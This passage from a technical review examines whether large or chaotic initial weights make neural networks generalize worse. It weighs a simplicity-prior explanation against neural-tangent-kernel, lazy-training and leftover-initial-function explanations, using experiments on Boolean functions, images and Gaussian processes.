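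Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by removing f_0 without changing the kernel. They took two copies of a network with identical initial weights, subtracted one output from the other, and divided the difference by √2, so that the combined output started at zero. They then trained both copies. On ten points from a sine curve, a ReLU network with initial weights ten times a standard size learned a jagged curve, while the version with zero initial output learned a smoother one. On the Boston house-price data, with 400 training and 106 test examples, the formula closely predicted the outputs of a network with 100,000 hidden units, and removing f_0 greatly reduced the test error.

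The trick also helped a narrower network, with four hidden layers of 400 units, classify handwritten digits. The network exceeded 90% accuracy on both training and test images after one pass through the data. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the advantage is largest early in training, because training gradually shrinks the error from f_0. These experiments show that the initial function can harm generalization, but because they used ReLU, they don't show how much of the failure of chaotic tanh networks it explains.

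### Kernels that are almost diagonal

The other failure occurs when K is close to zero for every pair of different inputs. The factor K(x*,X)K(X,X)^(−1) is then close to zero for any x* outside the training set, so the labels have almost no influence on predictions there.

The NTK of a deep network follows from a recursion alongside the one for the conjugate kernel Σ:

Kˡ(x, x′) = Σˡ(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] · Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′)

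For identical inputs, the factor in front of Kˡ⁻¹ converges to χ, which exceeds 1 in a chaotic network, so the NTK's diagonal entries grow exponentially with depth. For different inputs, the factor falls below 1 and the off-diagonal entries stay bounded. Relative to the diagonal, the off-diagonal entries therefore shrink faster in the NTK than in the conjugate kernel.

The table compares the two kernels for the earlier chaotic erf network (σ_w² = 4, no biases) on a pair of seven-bit strings that differ in one bit. Each number is the kernel's value for that pair divided by its value for identical strings.

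| Layer | Conjugate kernel | Neural tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 0.555 | 0.357 |
| 5 | 0.424 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.195 | 0.016 |

At layer 10, parity functions of degree 1 still account for 33% of the variance under the conjugate kernel, but only 13% under the NTK. A flat spectrum on odd degrees would give them 11%. A very wide network of this kind is therefore still noticeably biased towards low degrees at initialization, but the kernel that governs its training has almost no such bias.

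Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how this affects learning in very deep networks. In the chaotic regime, the label term in the formula shrinks roughly as l(χ_c/χ)^l, where l is the number of layers and χ_c is the slope of the correlation map at its stable fixed point. For the erf example, χ_c/χ is 0.846/1.53, or 0.55, which gives a depth scale of about 1.7 layers, compared with six for the correlations in the prior.

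Chaotic networks are nevertheless easy to train. When their kernel is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, all parts of the training error shrink at the same rate. In the ordered regime, all entries of the kernel become nearly equal, so gradient descent quickly learns the average label, but the time it needs to learn differences between inputs grows exponentially with depth. Ordered networks should still generalize if one can train them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that very deep, wide networks face a tradeoff between trainability and generalization. They compare chaotic networks to hash functions, which give similar inputs unrelated outputs.

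They checked this by training convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR10 images across a 20 × 20 grid of weight variances and depths. Deep in the chaotic regime, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered regime, training accuracy fell with depth while generalization improved. The predicted depth scales matched the boundaries where generalization failed in the chaotic regime and where training failed in the ordered regime.

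Depth is not necessary for a kernel to become diagonal. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, used networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a sine activation. They varied only σ, the standard deviation of the individual first-layer weights. The kernel for training the last layer of such a network is close to a Gaussian,

K(x, x′) ∝ exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2)

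so increasing σ makes even similar images unrelated. A single erf layer can't do this, because its flat ends still give similar inputs mostly the same output, however large the weights are. A sine keeps oscillating.

As σ grew, test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN fell towards chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. Mehta and colleagues call this extreme memorization. It persisted over a wide range of first-layer learning rates, which they tested in case a badly chosen step size had caused it, since the updates to the first layer become tiny relative to its weights. It also occurred in four-layer networks, and even when they froze the first layer, although the networks with a frozen first layer no longer fitted the training set perfectly.

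### Where the two explanations differ

The frozen-layer experiment supports the prior-based account as much as its rival, because the two are mathematically the same in that case. Training only the last layer of a very wide network with squared error produces a random draw from the Bayesian posterior under the network's prior, a result Yang and Salman review in an appendix. The part of f_0 that survives training is then the posterior's uncertainty about unseen inputs.

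The explanations also make the same prediction for very deep and strongly chaotic networks. Both kernels become diagonal, so the formula reduces to f(x*) = f_0(x*), and the sign at a new input is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chaotic limit also produces a uniform prior, and a learner with that prior does no better than chance. The networks of Xiao and colleagues that scored 10% therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

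Training all the layers gives different predictions from Bayesian updating at intermediate settings. For example, suppose the ten-layer erf network is trained on a single string with label +1 or −1, then tested on a string that differs in one bit and has the same label. The conjugate kernel, which corresponds to Bayesian updating, gives the right sign in about 55% of random initializations. The NTK, which corresponds to training all the layers, does so in about 50.4%, because the initial output has a typical size of 1.6 and the correction from the training example is only 1.6% as large at the new string as at the training string.

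If the initial function f_0 were zero, the NTK prediction would be 0.016 times the label, which is tiny but always has the right sign. A nearly diagonal kernel therefore need not reduce a classifier to chance by itself. Accuracy falls to chance here because f_0 is much larger than the remaining signal. The training-based explanation is thus sensitive to the size of the output, the loss function and which layers are trained, none of which affects the prior over thresholded functions in the same way.

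### Lazy training

A network whose kernel stays fixed cannot adapt its internal features to the task. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The weights barely move, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. The paper shows that this behaviour comes from the scale of the output and can occur at any width, although theorists had associated it with very wide networks.

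Their criterion compares how fast the error falls with how fast the network's gradients change. For squared error, training is lazy if

‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² is much less than 1

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α divides this quantity by α, as long as the initial output stays bounded. The reason is that a network with a large output scale needs only tiny weight changes to reach its labels. Large initial weights scale up the output of a bias-free ReLU network, so they also lead to lazy training.

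To measure how lazy training affects test error, they generated data with a network of three ReLU units on 100-dimensional inputs and trained a network of 50 units on 1,000 examples. They paired the units so that the initial output was exactly zero, but test error still rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. With small weights, the units turned towards the three directions that generated the data, which the units could not do in the lazy regime. Stopping training at the best moment did not remove the difference in test error.

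This result is harder to explain by the prior than the failures of sine and deep chaotic networks. Scaling the weights of a bias-free ReLU network does not change which thresholded functions it computes, and setting f_0 to zero removes the random initial function, so the scale must have acted through training. However, the task was to predict real numbers, where output size matters more than in classification.

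In image classification, lazy networks seem to fail differently from chaotic ones. On CIFAR10, a wide version of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A wide ResNet, which has residual connections, reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy VGG-11 and ResNet reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training images, so they failed to fit the data, whereas chaotic networks fit it perfectly and fail on new images. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to kernels whose eigenvalues differ too much in size, the opposite of the flat spectrum in the chaotic regime.

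The loss function can also worsen generalization at large weights. Mehta and colleagues found that ReLU networks with one hidden layer generalized worse as the initial weights grew, though the drop was smaller than with sine and levelled off. They attribute the drop to the cross-entropy loss, which turns the outputs into class probabilities. When the initial outputs are close to zero, all classes start with about equal probability, so every image of a given class produces the same error signal. When the outputs are very large, the network starts out almost certain that each image belongs to some random class. Images it classifies correctly produce no signal, and the signals from the others depend on which wrong class the network chose. Updates for different images of the same class then reinforce each other less.

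Mehta and colleagues measured this by averaging the inner product between the gradients of different examples in the same class, relative to the gradients' typical size. The measure fell as the weights grew, and it correlated with test accuracy across their three data sets. For a network with one output, the inner product of two examples' gradients is their NTK entry multiplied by the two error signals, so the measure combines the effect of a diagonal kernel with that of the loss. Mehta and colleagues suggest dividing the outputs by a larger constant before computing the probabilities. This would undo the effect of scale in a ReLU network, but in a deep tanh network it would leave the correlations between inputs unchanged.

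### Networks whose kernel changes

The formula for f(x*) assumes a fixed kernel, and this assumption is weakest for deep chaotic networks of ordinary width. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the NTK changes substantially during training in chaotic ReLU and tanh networks, especially in deeper ones. It concludes that NTK theory describes only shallow networks in this regime. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) proves that, with a constant learning rate, the change in the kernel after even one step of gradient descent grows without limit as depth increases. Such networks can still train lazily, but only if one multiplies their output by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

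These results are consistent with the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, who set the learning rate to a tenth of the theoretical maximum. In the chaotic regime that maximum shrinks exponentially with depth, and smaller steps keep a network closer to the fixed-kernel prediction. Xiao and colleagues also say that their theory does not directly apply to networks that are too narrow or are trained with large learning rates.

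The formula can therefore suggest hypotheses about the ten-layer tanh networks of width 40 in the Boolean experiments, but it can't reliably predict their behavior. As the kernel changes during training, it might recover some of the similarity between inputs that it initially lacks, or it might change in ways that don't help. The theory of infinitely wide networks isn't enough to determine which will happen.

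### Matching the kernel to the target

A fixed kernel can also explain successful learning. With unlimited data, the part of the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt), where t is training time, so a network quickly learns targets made of eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Such targets are said to have high kernel–target alignment. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, proved that wide networks of fixed depth, given enough data, approximately follow this rule on new inputs as well as on the training set. In a chaotic network with a flat spectrum, no target is better aligned than any other.

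Yang and Salman tested a simple version of this idea by training networks on 128-bit inputs. Each target was a random combination of ten parity functions, all of the same degree, from 0 to 3. They trained ReLU networks of width 1,000 with up to ten hidden layers for 100,000 steps, drawing 1,000 new inputs at each step. They then compared the lowest validation loss with the fraction of the kernel's variance at the target's degree.

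Networks with a larger fraction generally had a lower loss, but the relationship was imprecise and depended on the degree and on whether Yang and Salman trained all the layers or only the last. The fraction still predicted that the best depth increases with the degree of the target, and that adding more layers beyond this depth makes learning worse. When they trained all the layers on real images, either handwritten digits or CIFAR10, networks with about five layers did best.

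A further comparison by Yang and Salman included erf networks with σ_w² from 1 to 5 and up to five layers. The NTK usually has a larger fraction of its variance at high degrees than the conjugate kernel does, so training all the layers should help with complex targets, and training only the last layer should help with simple ones. But for erf networks, training only the last layer was never better, even where the conjugate kernel had the larger fraction. Yang and Salman describe the fraction as a rough indicator and leave a better one to future work.

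This evidence applies only indirectly to chaotic networks. The main experiment used ReLU with a fixed weight variance, so it varied the spectrum through depth rather than chaos. The networks also saw new strings at every step, so the validation loss also reflected how quickly they learned from a huge supply of data, which is different from generalizing from half of a small truth table.

The reviewer objected, on the basis of alignment, that kernel theory had already made the puzzle of generalization "relatively well understood". Mingard and colleagues replied that alignment does not explain why a model and a task match. They added that they had derived similar error formulas using random matrix theory, but had tried and failed to turn them into a general explanation for continuous functions. The reviewer then recommended publication.

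For Boolean functions, this answer understates what kernel theory explains. The ordering theorem of Yang and Salman and the kernel recursion together show why a low-degree target aligns with a ReLU kernel. They don't explain why real targets tend to be simple, but the prior-based account also takes that as given.

In the same exchange, Mingard and colleagues report that ordinary training on a task with C classes often reduces the last layer's features to C eigenfunctions, while an infinitely wide network keeps all its initial ones. In their experience both kinds of network generalize reasonably well, so they regard feature learning as a secondary improvement. On CIFAR10, the lazy VGG-11 was 28 percentage points less accurate than the standard one but still more than 50 points above chance, which fits their view only if a "secondary" improvement can be large.

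## Do networks trained from chaotic initializations generalize worse?

Starting a tanh network with larger weights changes its prior. If the prior explains why networks generalize, this change should lead to more errors on simple targets. Mingard and colleagues tested this on seven-bit functions, where they could choose the target's complexity, and then on longer strings and images. Larger initial weights did lead to more errors on simple targets.

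The prior-based account also predicts that the difference will shrink as targets become more complex. This tests the account less than its prediction for simple targets does, because almost any theory predicts the same shrinkage. For a typical target of maximum complexity, the known labels carry no information about the others, so every learner gets about half of those wrong.

### The seven-bit experiment

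The networks had ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. For each target, the researchers trained networks from 1,000 random initializations at σ_w = 1 and 1,000 at σ_w = 8. Each run used a new random set of 64 training rows. Training stopped as soon as the network classified all 64 correctly, and the test error was the fraction of the other 64 rows that it misclassified.

The baseline learner picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training rows, so its average error is 50%. Its error in a single run typically differs from 50% by about six percentage points, but the average over 1,000 runs would differ by only about 0.2 points. The experiment can therefore detect even a small advantage over guessing.

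The training rows are also very useful to a network that treats similar inputs alike, because with half the table labelled, more than 99% of the unseen rows differ from at least one training row by one bit.

On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on the most complex ones.

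In the supplement, the researchers varied depth as well as σ_w. Moving further into the chaotic regime increased the error. Reducing σ_w below 1 made no appreciable difference, even when the weights were so small that the network was effectively linear. The errors matched the pattern in the measured prior P(K), which is also nearly the same for all σ_w up to 1 and shifts towards complex functions above that. Tanh networks trained with a different optimizer, Adam, also generalized worse as σ_w increased.

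### How simple the simple targets were

The way the researchers generated targets affects what these results mean. For each possible number of 1s, they took tables with that many 1s and shuffled the rows at random. They then grouped the tables by LZ complexity and used one from each group as a target.

A random shuffle rarely produces a regular pattern, so most of the simple tables it yields have very few 1s or very few 0s. A table with two or three 1s in random places has an LZ complexity of about 30, and always predicting 0 is correct on about 98% of its rows. The comparison on the simplest targets therefore largely measured whether a network learns that nearly all the outputs are the same.

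The experiment also used one target per level of complexity, so a different choice of target could have changed the error at a particular level. Some functions with short descriptions are hard for networks to learn, as the five-bit results on parity and on the table that repeats 1001 showed.

In other experiments, the researchers used patterned targets, such as the five-bit table that repeats 0011. This function outputs the second-to-last input bit. Half of its outputs are 1, so always giving the same answer would be no better than guessing. Networks with σ_w = 1 could learn the function from 16 of its 32 rows, so their success isn't limited to nearly constant targets.

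### The functions that the networks learned

Test error measures how often a network is wrong but not what kind of function it has learned, so Mingard and colleagues recorded the LZ complexity of every learned function for targets of complexity 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5.

The most common function that networks learned at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the functions they learned at σ_w = 8 were typically more complex. The gap in error between the two kinds of network narrowed as the target became more complex.

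A function that is too simple can still be nearly right. Suppose that only two of the 128 outputs are 1. About a quarter of random training sets contain neither of them, so the constant function 0 fits all the training labels. A network that learns this function gets only two of the 64 unseen rows wrong. A network that learns an overly complex function fits the same labels but outputs 1 on many unseen rows, though nothing in the training data suggests it.

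The results were similar when all 1,000 networks trained on the same 64 rows, so differences between training sets don't explain the contrast. In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues describe the failure at σ_w = 8 as a case of "the classic problem of overfitting and large variance". Too many functions fit the data, and the network's bias is too weak to keep it from learning one that generalizes poorly.

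### Capping the complexity

The researchers also applied the complexity cutoff from their unbiased learner to trained networks. They trained 5,000 networks on 100 of the 128 rows, then discarded every network whose function exceeded the cutoff. Because this filtering happens after training, it only shows how much the complex functions contribute to the average error.

At σ_w = 1, raising the cutoff above the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because training rarely ended on one of the more complex functions this allowed. For chaotic networks, complex functions can cause errors as large as they do for the unbiased learner, according to the supplement.

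In the main paper's example, the complexities of the functions learned by the two kinds of network didn't overlap. In 10,000 samples, every network with σ_w = 8 learned a function with a complexity of about 70 or more, and every network with σ_w = 1 learned one with a complexity of about 70 or less. The networks were trained on 100 labels, so the learned functions could differ only on the remaining 28 rows.

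This lack of overlap also limits the experiment. With a low cutoff, no chaotic networks were left, so there was no way to check whether chaotic networks generalize well when they learn simple functions.

According to the supplement, they are absent in the five-bit version of the experiment because chaotic networks start from complex functions and training doesn't take them to simple ones. This is compatible with both the prior-based account and the view that part of the initial function survives training.

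### Longer strings

Seven-bit functions are unusual because a training set can contain half of all possible inputs. The researchers therefore added a test with 128-bit strings, of which there are about 3×10^38. They trained ten-layer tanh networks with 256 units per layer on 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 random strings and tested them on 1,024 others.

Similarity between inputs helps much less here. Even with 16,384 training strings, the one closest to a given test string typically differs from it in about 42 bits, so a network can't succeed by copying the label of a near neighbour. It has to combine weak evidence from many examples.

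The easiest target copied the first input bit. The others were the parity of the first three bits, the parity of all 128 bits, and a random function. Networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 2 learned to copy the first bit, and networks with larger initial weights began to learn it when they had enough data. As the targets became more complex, the networks could no longer learn them from the available examples.

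In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers describe the same test more strongly than in the supplement, writing that networks with slightly larger σ_w "don't generalise at all". For tanh networks without biases, σ_w = 2 is well past the boundary between order and chaos, so a chaotic initialization does not by itself prevent generalization.

A rough kernel calculation suggests why more data helps. Suppose that a very wide network's kernel value for two strings with a small overlap c is s·c times its value for identical strings, where s is small if the network is deep and chaotic. With bits coded as ±1 and training on squared error, the part of the output that depends correctly on the first bit reaches half its full size with about 128/s training examples, or 1,280 for s = 0.1 and 12,800 for s = 0.01. By this estimate, larger weights raise the number of examples the network needs, so with a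 fixed training set the network can appear completely unable to learn.

The same reasoning shows why parity of three bits is much harder. There are 341,376 three-bit parity functions on 128 bits, and the kernel treats them all alike. A network with a fixed kernel would need well over 100,000 examples to learn one of them, whatever its weight scale. To learn one from 16,384 examples, a network would have to change its features during training.

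### Handwritten digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected tanh networks to classify images from all ten classes of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and of CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. The networks had 2 to 10 hidden layers of 200 units each, and they again stopped training each network when it first classified every training image correctly.

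Test error increased with σ_w and with depth on both data sets. According to the supplement, the results held across different learning rates, batch sizes and layer widths. These networks were far less accurate than the best image classifiers, partly because a fully connected architecture doesn't encode how pixels are arranged, but comparing weight scales doesn't require high accuracy.

To make the MNIST task more complex, the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones. They compared ten-layer networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 2, training 1,000 networks with 0%, 25%, and 50% of the labels corrupted. With correct labels, the σ_w = 1 networks did significantly better, but their advantage shrank as more labels were corrupted.

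The shrinking advantage resembles the Boolean results, but corrupted labels are an imperfect substitute for a complex target. A complex Boolean function has a correct output for every row, whereas a corrupted digit label is wrong, and a network that fits it learns nothing useful about other images. Noise also reduces what any learner can infer from the labels, so one would expect the better network's advantage to shrink regardless of what caused that advantage. The comparison with correct labels is therefore more informative.

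In the 2025 thesis, Mingard repeated the image test with wider networks (ten layers of 1,024 tanh units) and sorted the digits into two classes. Test error grew as σ_w increased and the Zipf exponent *a* of the prior fell. The measured errors lay between two theoretical limits.

The lower limit is the smallest error possible for a given *a*, assuming the most helpful ranking of functions. The upper limit also depends on the rank of the true labelling in the prior, which nobody can measure for 10,000 images. Mingard estimated this rank by assuming that the upper limit equals the observed error at σ_w = 1 and that the rank is the same at every σ_w. The estimate is about 2^278 out of 2^10,000.

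The errors therefore agree with the upper limit automatically at σ_w = 1, and only the larger weight scales test the limit. The assumption of a constant rank is also doubtful, since the true labelling may rank lower in a chaotic network. Mingard says the estimate probably makes the upper limit too low. A higher limit would still be consistent with the errors but would constrain them less.

### Predictions without gradient descent

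All of these tests come from one group and use networks trained by gradient descent. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) contains earlier evidence that avoids both limitations. It uses the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network to calculate the exact Bayesian prediction from the training data, and measures test accuracy at each point on a grid of σ_w² and σ_b² values.

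The Gaussian processes were highly accurate near the boundary between order and chaos. Farther from the boundary, accuracy fell towards chance, and it fell more quickly for deeper networks. The best Gaussian processes were competitive with the best fully connected networks trained on the same task.

No weights change in this calculation, so a failure of gradient descent can't explain the loss of accuracy. The prior and the data fully determine the prediction. The result therefore directly supports the prior-based account for Bayesian learners, but it applies to trained networks only to the extent that they behave like Bayesian learners.

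The map also fits the correlation calculations, in which the original similarities between inputs persist through many layers only near the boundary. On the ordered side, the biases make all inputs look alike. The seven-bit networks with small weights avoided this problem because they started without biases and so were nearly linear instead of nearly constant. Whether a low σ_w is harmful therefore depends on σ_b and depth.

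Valle Pérez and colleagues had found a related pattern in 2018, when they calculated how their upper limit on the error depends on the weight and bias variances. For CIFAR10, the limit was lowest near the transition between the two regimes. For convolutional networks, it changed more sharply with the weight variance and depended more on the bias variance. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error, but the settings that gave a low limit match those that gave the Gaussian processes high accuracy.

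Xiao and colleagues independently found that deeply chaotic convolutional networks fitted their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The effect of chaos on test error is therefore not limited to fully connected networks, Boolean functions or one group's training procedure.

### Large weights that do no harm

A larger σ_w does not always worsen generalization. At 128 bits, networks with σ_w = 2 learned the simplest target. In modular-sum experiments by Teney and colleagues, a larger prefactor, which works much like a larger σ_w, helped some networks learn the higher-frequency targets.

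The prior-based account predicts that large initial weights worsen generalization only on targets that the ordinary prior favours. An ordinary ReLU prior can give a rapidly varying function, such as a modular sum, a low probability even if its description is short, so the modular-sum results are consistent with the account.

Training can also move a network away from its initial weight scale. Mingard points out that strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, could bring a chaotic network back towards the ordered regime. The prior at the initial σ_w would then be a poor guide to the final network. Mingard trained chaotic networks with fairly standard settings, and argues in the thesis that they mostly found solutions near their initial weight scale. The Boolean and image results show how such networks perform when they first fit the data, so they don't show what longer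 training or stronger weight decay would do.

### Whether the networks are too small and artificial

The reviewer who called the seven-bit network unrealistic in the *Peer Review File* also rejected the image experiments as preliminary and not solid enough to support the paper's claims. The reviewer suggested that the title name the exact network (ten layers, 40 units and seven Boolean variables) because the evidence did not extend beyond it.

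The researchers' main reply was that the problem they wanted to explain already arises in the small network. This reply rests partly on these experiments, in which the seven-bit network overfit when its initial weights were large. They accepted that engineers need larger networks for the best performance, but argued that explaining why networks generalize at all doesn't require the added complexity.

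They also argued that size made little difference where they could check it. They compared a ten-layer network of width 64 with an approximation to an infinitely wide one, made by training only the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer. The two networks learned functions of similar complexity. They added the 128-bit test during the review to answer the same objection.

The reviewer did not change position, but the other two recommended publication. One liked the use of a small, controllable problem and asked the researchers to make the larger experiments more prominent. The other found the Boolean analysis sound but called the work on real data preliminary.

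The objection is weak against the basic finding, because test error rose with σ_w in fully connected networks with widths from 40 to 1,024, on Boolean functions and on images, and other groups found failures in convolutional networks and Gaussian processes. It is stronger against the detailed explanation, because Mingard and colleagues could compare errors with a well-measured prior over complexity only for very small inputs. For images, they had only a rougher measure of complexity and could not calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

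The chaotic regime may not matter much in practice. The researchers acknowledge that practitioners don't typically use these activations and weight scales, and they call the σ_w = 8 network "artefactual". Modern networks usually use ReLU or a smooth variant, often with layer normalization, and Teney and colleagues found that these components largely remove the effect of weight scale on the functions computed by networks with random weights.

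The experiments used large weights to weaken the simplicity bias that ordinary networks have. This is a valid way to test the bias's effect, even though the setting is artificial, but it does not show that networks used in practice are at risk of the same failure. None of the experiments involved a transformer trained from a chaotic initialization, so the link between weight scale and test error remains an extrapolation for the architecture behind current language models.

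## Is the weaker prior the cause of the worse generalization?

Raising σ_w in a tanh network weakens its preference for simple functions, but it also makes the initial function harder to remove by training. It also brings the neural tangent kernel closer to diagonal, so the training labels have less influence on the network's predictions for other inputs. Test error rises, and any of these changes could be responsible.

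In Gaussian process calculations, exact Bayesian predictions also get worse deep in the chaotic regime, so a weak prior is enough to make a learner that follows Bayes' rule generalize worse. It has not yet been shown that networks trained by gradient descent do worse for the same reason.

### Predicting the learned functions from the prior

Mingard and colleagues tried to predict which functions trained networks learn from the prior and the data alone. Suppose a function f gives the wrong label on a fraction ε(f) of all rows. A random training set of m rows avoids all of those errors with probability of about (1 − ε(f))^m. Bayes' rule keeps only the functions that fit, so averaging over training sets gives

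P(f | S) ≈ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

There are too many functions to evaluate this one by one, so the researchers grouped them by LZ complexity:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) (1 − ε(K))^m

The last factor is an average over the five functions of complexity K that make the fewest errors. It depends on the target and m, but not on the network. Any difference between the formula's predictions for σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 therefore comes entirely from P(K), which depends on the network but not on the data.

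For example, with 64 training rows, a function that is wrong on a quarter of the table has a factor of 0.75^64, or about 10^(−8). At σ_w = 1, where P(K) is nearly flat, this factor nearly eliminates complex functions when the target is simple. At σ_w = 8, the group estimates that complex functions have more than 10^12 times the total prior probability of the constant functions, so they can remain probable even after a 10^8-fold reduction.

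The formula relies on three approximations. One replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which is reasonable if P(S) varies little between training sets. Another treats the training rows as if the same row could be drawn twice. For a function with five errors in 128 rows, this gives a 7.8% chance of fitting 64 training labels, although the exact chance is 2.9%.

Using only the five best functions at each complexity is the most doubtful step. A typical complex function is wrong on about half the rows and fits 64 labels with a probability of about 5×10^(−20). The formula gives all functions at that complexity the much higher probability of the best five. This exaggerates the weight of complex functions, so it could make the prediction for σ_w = 8 look right for the wrong reason. Mingard and colleagues call the step an ansatz, an assumed form justified by its success.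 Using the single best function or the best 50 instead of five made little difference.

They compared the formula's predictions with networks trained from 1,000 initializations, using targets of complexity 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5 and several training-set sizes. The predictions matched the main pattern in the results. Networks with σ_w = 1 learned functions near or below the target's complexity, networks with σ_w = 8 learned more complex ones, and the two kinds of network became more alike for complex targets.

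One reviewer asked twice for a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and measured distributions. The researchers added tests to the supplement, but the means differed significantly in all but two cases. With so many trained networks, however, even a small discrepancy is statistically significant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a better guide, since it is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. It averaged 2.26 between the networks trained at the two weight scales, but only 0.27 and 0.28 between prediction and measurement. The formula's predictions are therefore not exact, but they are much closer to the measurements than the two kinds of network are to each other.

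This success does not show that the weaker prior causes the worse generalization. P(K) is also the distribution of complexity among the networks before training. If training fits the 64 labels and leaves most of the other outputs near their random initial values, networks with σ_w = 8 will also end up with complex functions. An explanation based on what remains of the initial function therefore predicts much the same histograms.

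### How close training comes to Bayesian sampling

The group also used a nearly infinitely wide network, which approximates the exact Bayesian posterior without the crude grouping step. For the same three targets and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 rows, this network gave much the same distributions of complexity as the formula and as networks with all layers trained. These runs used squared error, for which the Gaussian process calculation is nearly exact.

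Agreement in complexity is weaker than agreement on individual functions, since two learners can favour different functions of the same complexity. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and co-workers had tested for agreement on individual functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They estimated how often SGD produced each function on a test set and compared this with the function's Bayesian probability, which they calculated from a Gaussian process. They reported that the two were close for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and film reviews.

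Those networks had typical initializations and learning rates. At these settings, the conjugate kernel that determines the prior and the neural tangent kernel that governs training favour similar functions, so we would expect training to resemble Bayesian sampling. The two kernels favour different functions in the chaotic regime, as the ten-layer erf example shows. A close match at ordinary settings is therefore poor evidence that training still resembles Bayesian sampling at σ_w = 8.

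Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the 2021 study's Bayesian calculation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. The trained networks in that study had finite width, so their agreement with the calculation is still informative. But it can't show how finite networks would behave if one sampled their weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data.

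### ReLU networks and the choice of loss

The strongest evidence against a pure prior account comes from the supplement to the 2025 paper. To answer a reviewer's question about how the test error of ReLU networks depends on σ_w, Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer ReLU and tanh networks on seven-bit functions at several weight scales, with either cross-entropy or squared-error loss.

| Activation | Effect of larger σ_w on P(f) | Test error with cross-entropy | Test error with squared error |
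|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Almost none | Changes little | Rises |
| Tanh | Weakens the simplicity bias | Rises | Rises |

When ReLU networks are trained with squared error, they generalize worse as σ_w grows although their prior stays the same, so a weaker prior can't be the cause in this case. Large initial weights can evidently harm generalization through their effect on training alone. A rise in test error at large σ_w is therefore not by itself evidence that a weaker prior causes worse generalization.

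In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers attribute the contrast to the scale of the targets. Doubling σ_w makes the outputs of a bias-free ReLU network with ten hidden layers 2,048 times as large, but squared error still requires outputs of +1 or −1 on the training examples. On other inputs, what remains of the initial function therefore overwhelms the influence of the labels. Cross-entropy has no fixed target, so a large output with the right sign can stay as it is. An output with the wrong sign has to change by about its own size, so the corrections grow along with the initial function.

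The supplement also describes the failure in terms of margins, the distances from the training examples to the boundary between the two classes. One caption links small margins to small σ_w, and another links them to large σ_w. Only the second caption fits the explanation, because an output of ±1 is a tiny margin for a function whose values elsewhere reach the thousands.

The cross-entropy results support the prior-based account. Output scale has little effect on ReLU networks under this loss, so it probably isn't the main reason tanh networks get worse. Tanh networks also get worse even though their outputs grow much less than those of ReLU networks. Their hidden units can't exceed 1 in size, so once the units saturate, doubling σ_w only about doubles the output.

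However, this comparison does not separate the effect of the prior from that of the tangent kernel. Larger weights weaken a tanh network's prior and make its tangent kernel more diagonal, but do neither in a ReLU network. The experiment rules out output scale as a full explanation of the tanh results under cross-entropy, but either the weaker prior or the more diagonal kernel could explain them.

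### Finding networks by guessing

Instead of using gradient descent, one can draw random weights until a network fits the training data. The resulting networks are exact samples from the Bayesian posterior at finite width. Chiang and colleagues used this procedure, which they called Guess and Check, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They reported that guessed networks generalized about as well as SGD-trained ones with a similar loss, and proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

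Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the term for the claim that the relative volumes of different regions are the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces. The prior-based account needs this version as well, because even if guessed networks generalize well, gradient descent could find quite different ones.

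Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment of Chiang and colleagues and found that its initial weight scale had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 small convolutional ReLU networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 examples. When they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing reached 82.8%. With a standard, smaller weight scale, SGD reached 96.3%, while the change did not affect guessing.

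This comes close to a controlled test of whether large weights can worsen generalization without changing the prior. The networks had no biases, so the prior P(f) is the same at both weight scales. Test accuracy still fell by almost 13 percentage points when the weights were large, so the cause must lie in training.

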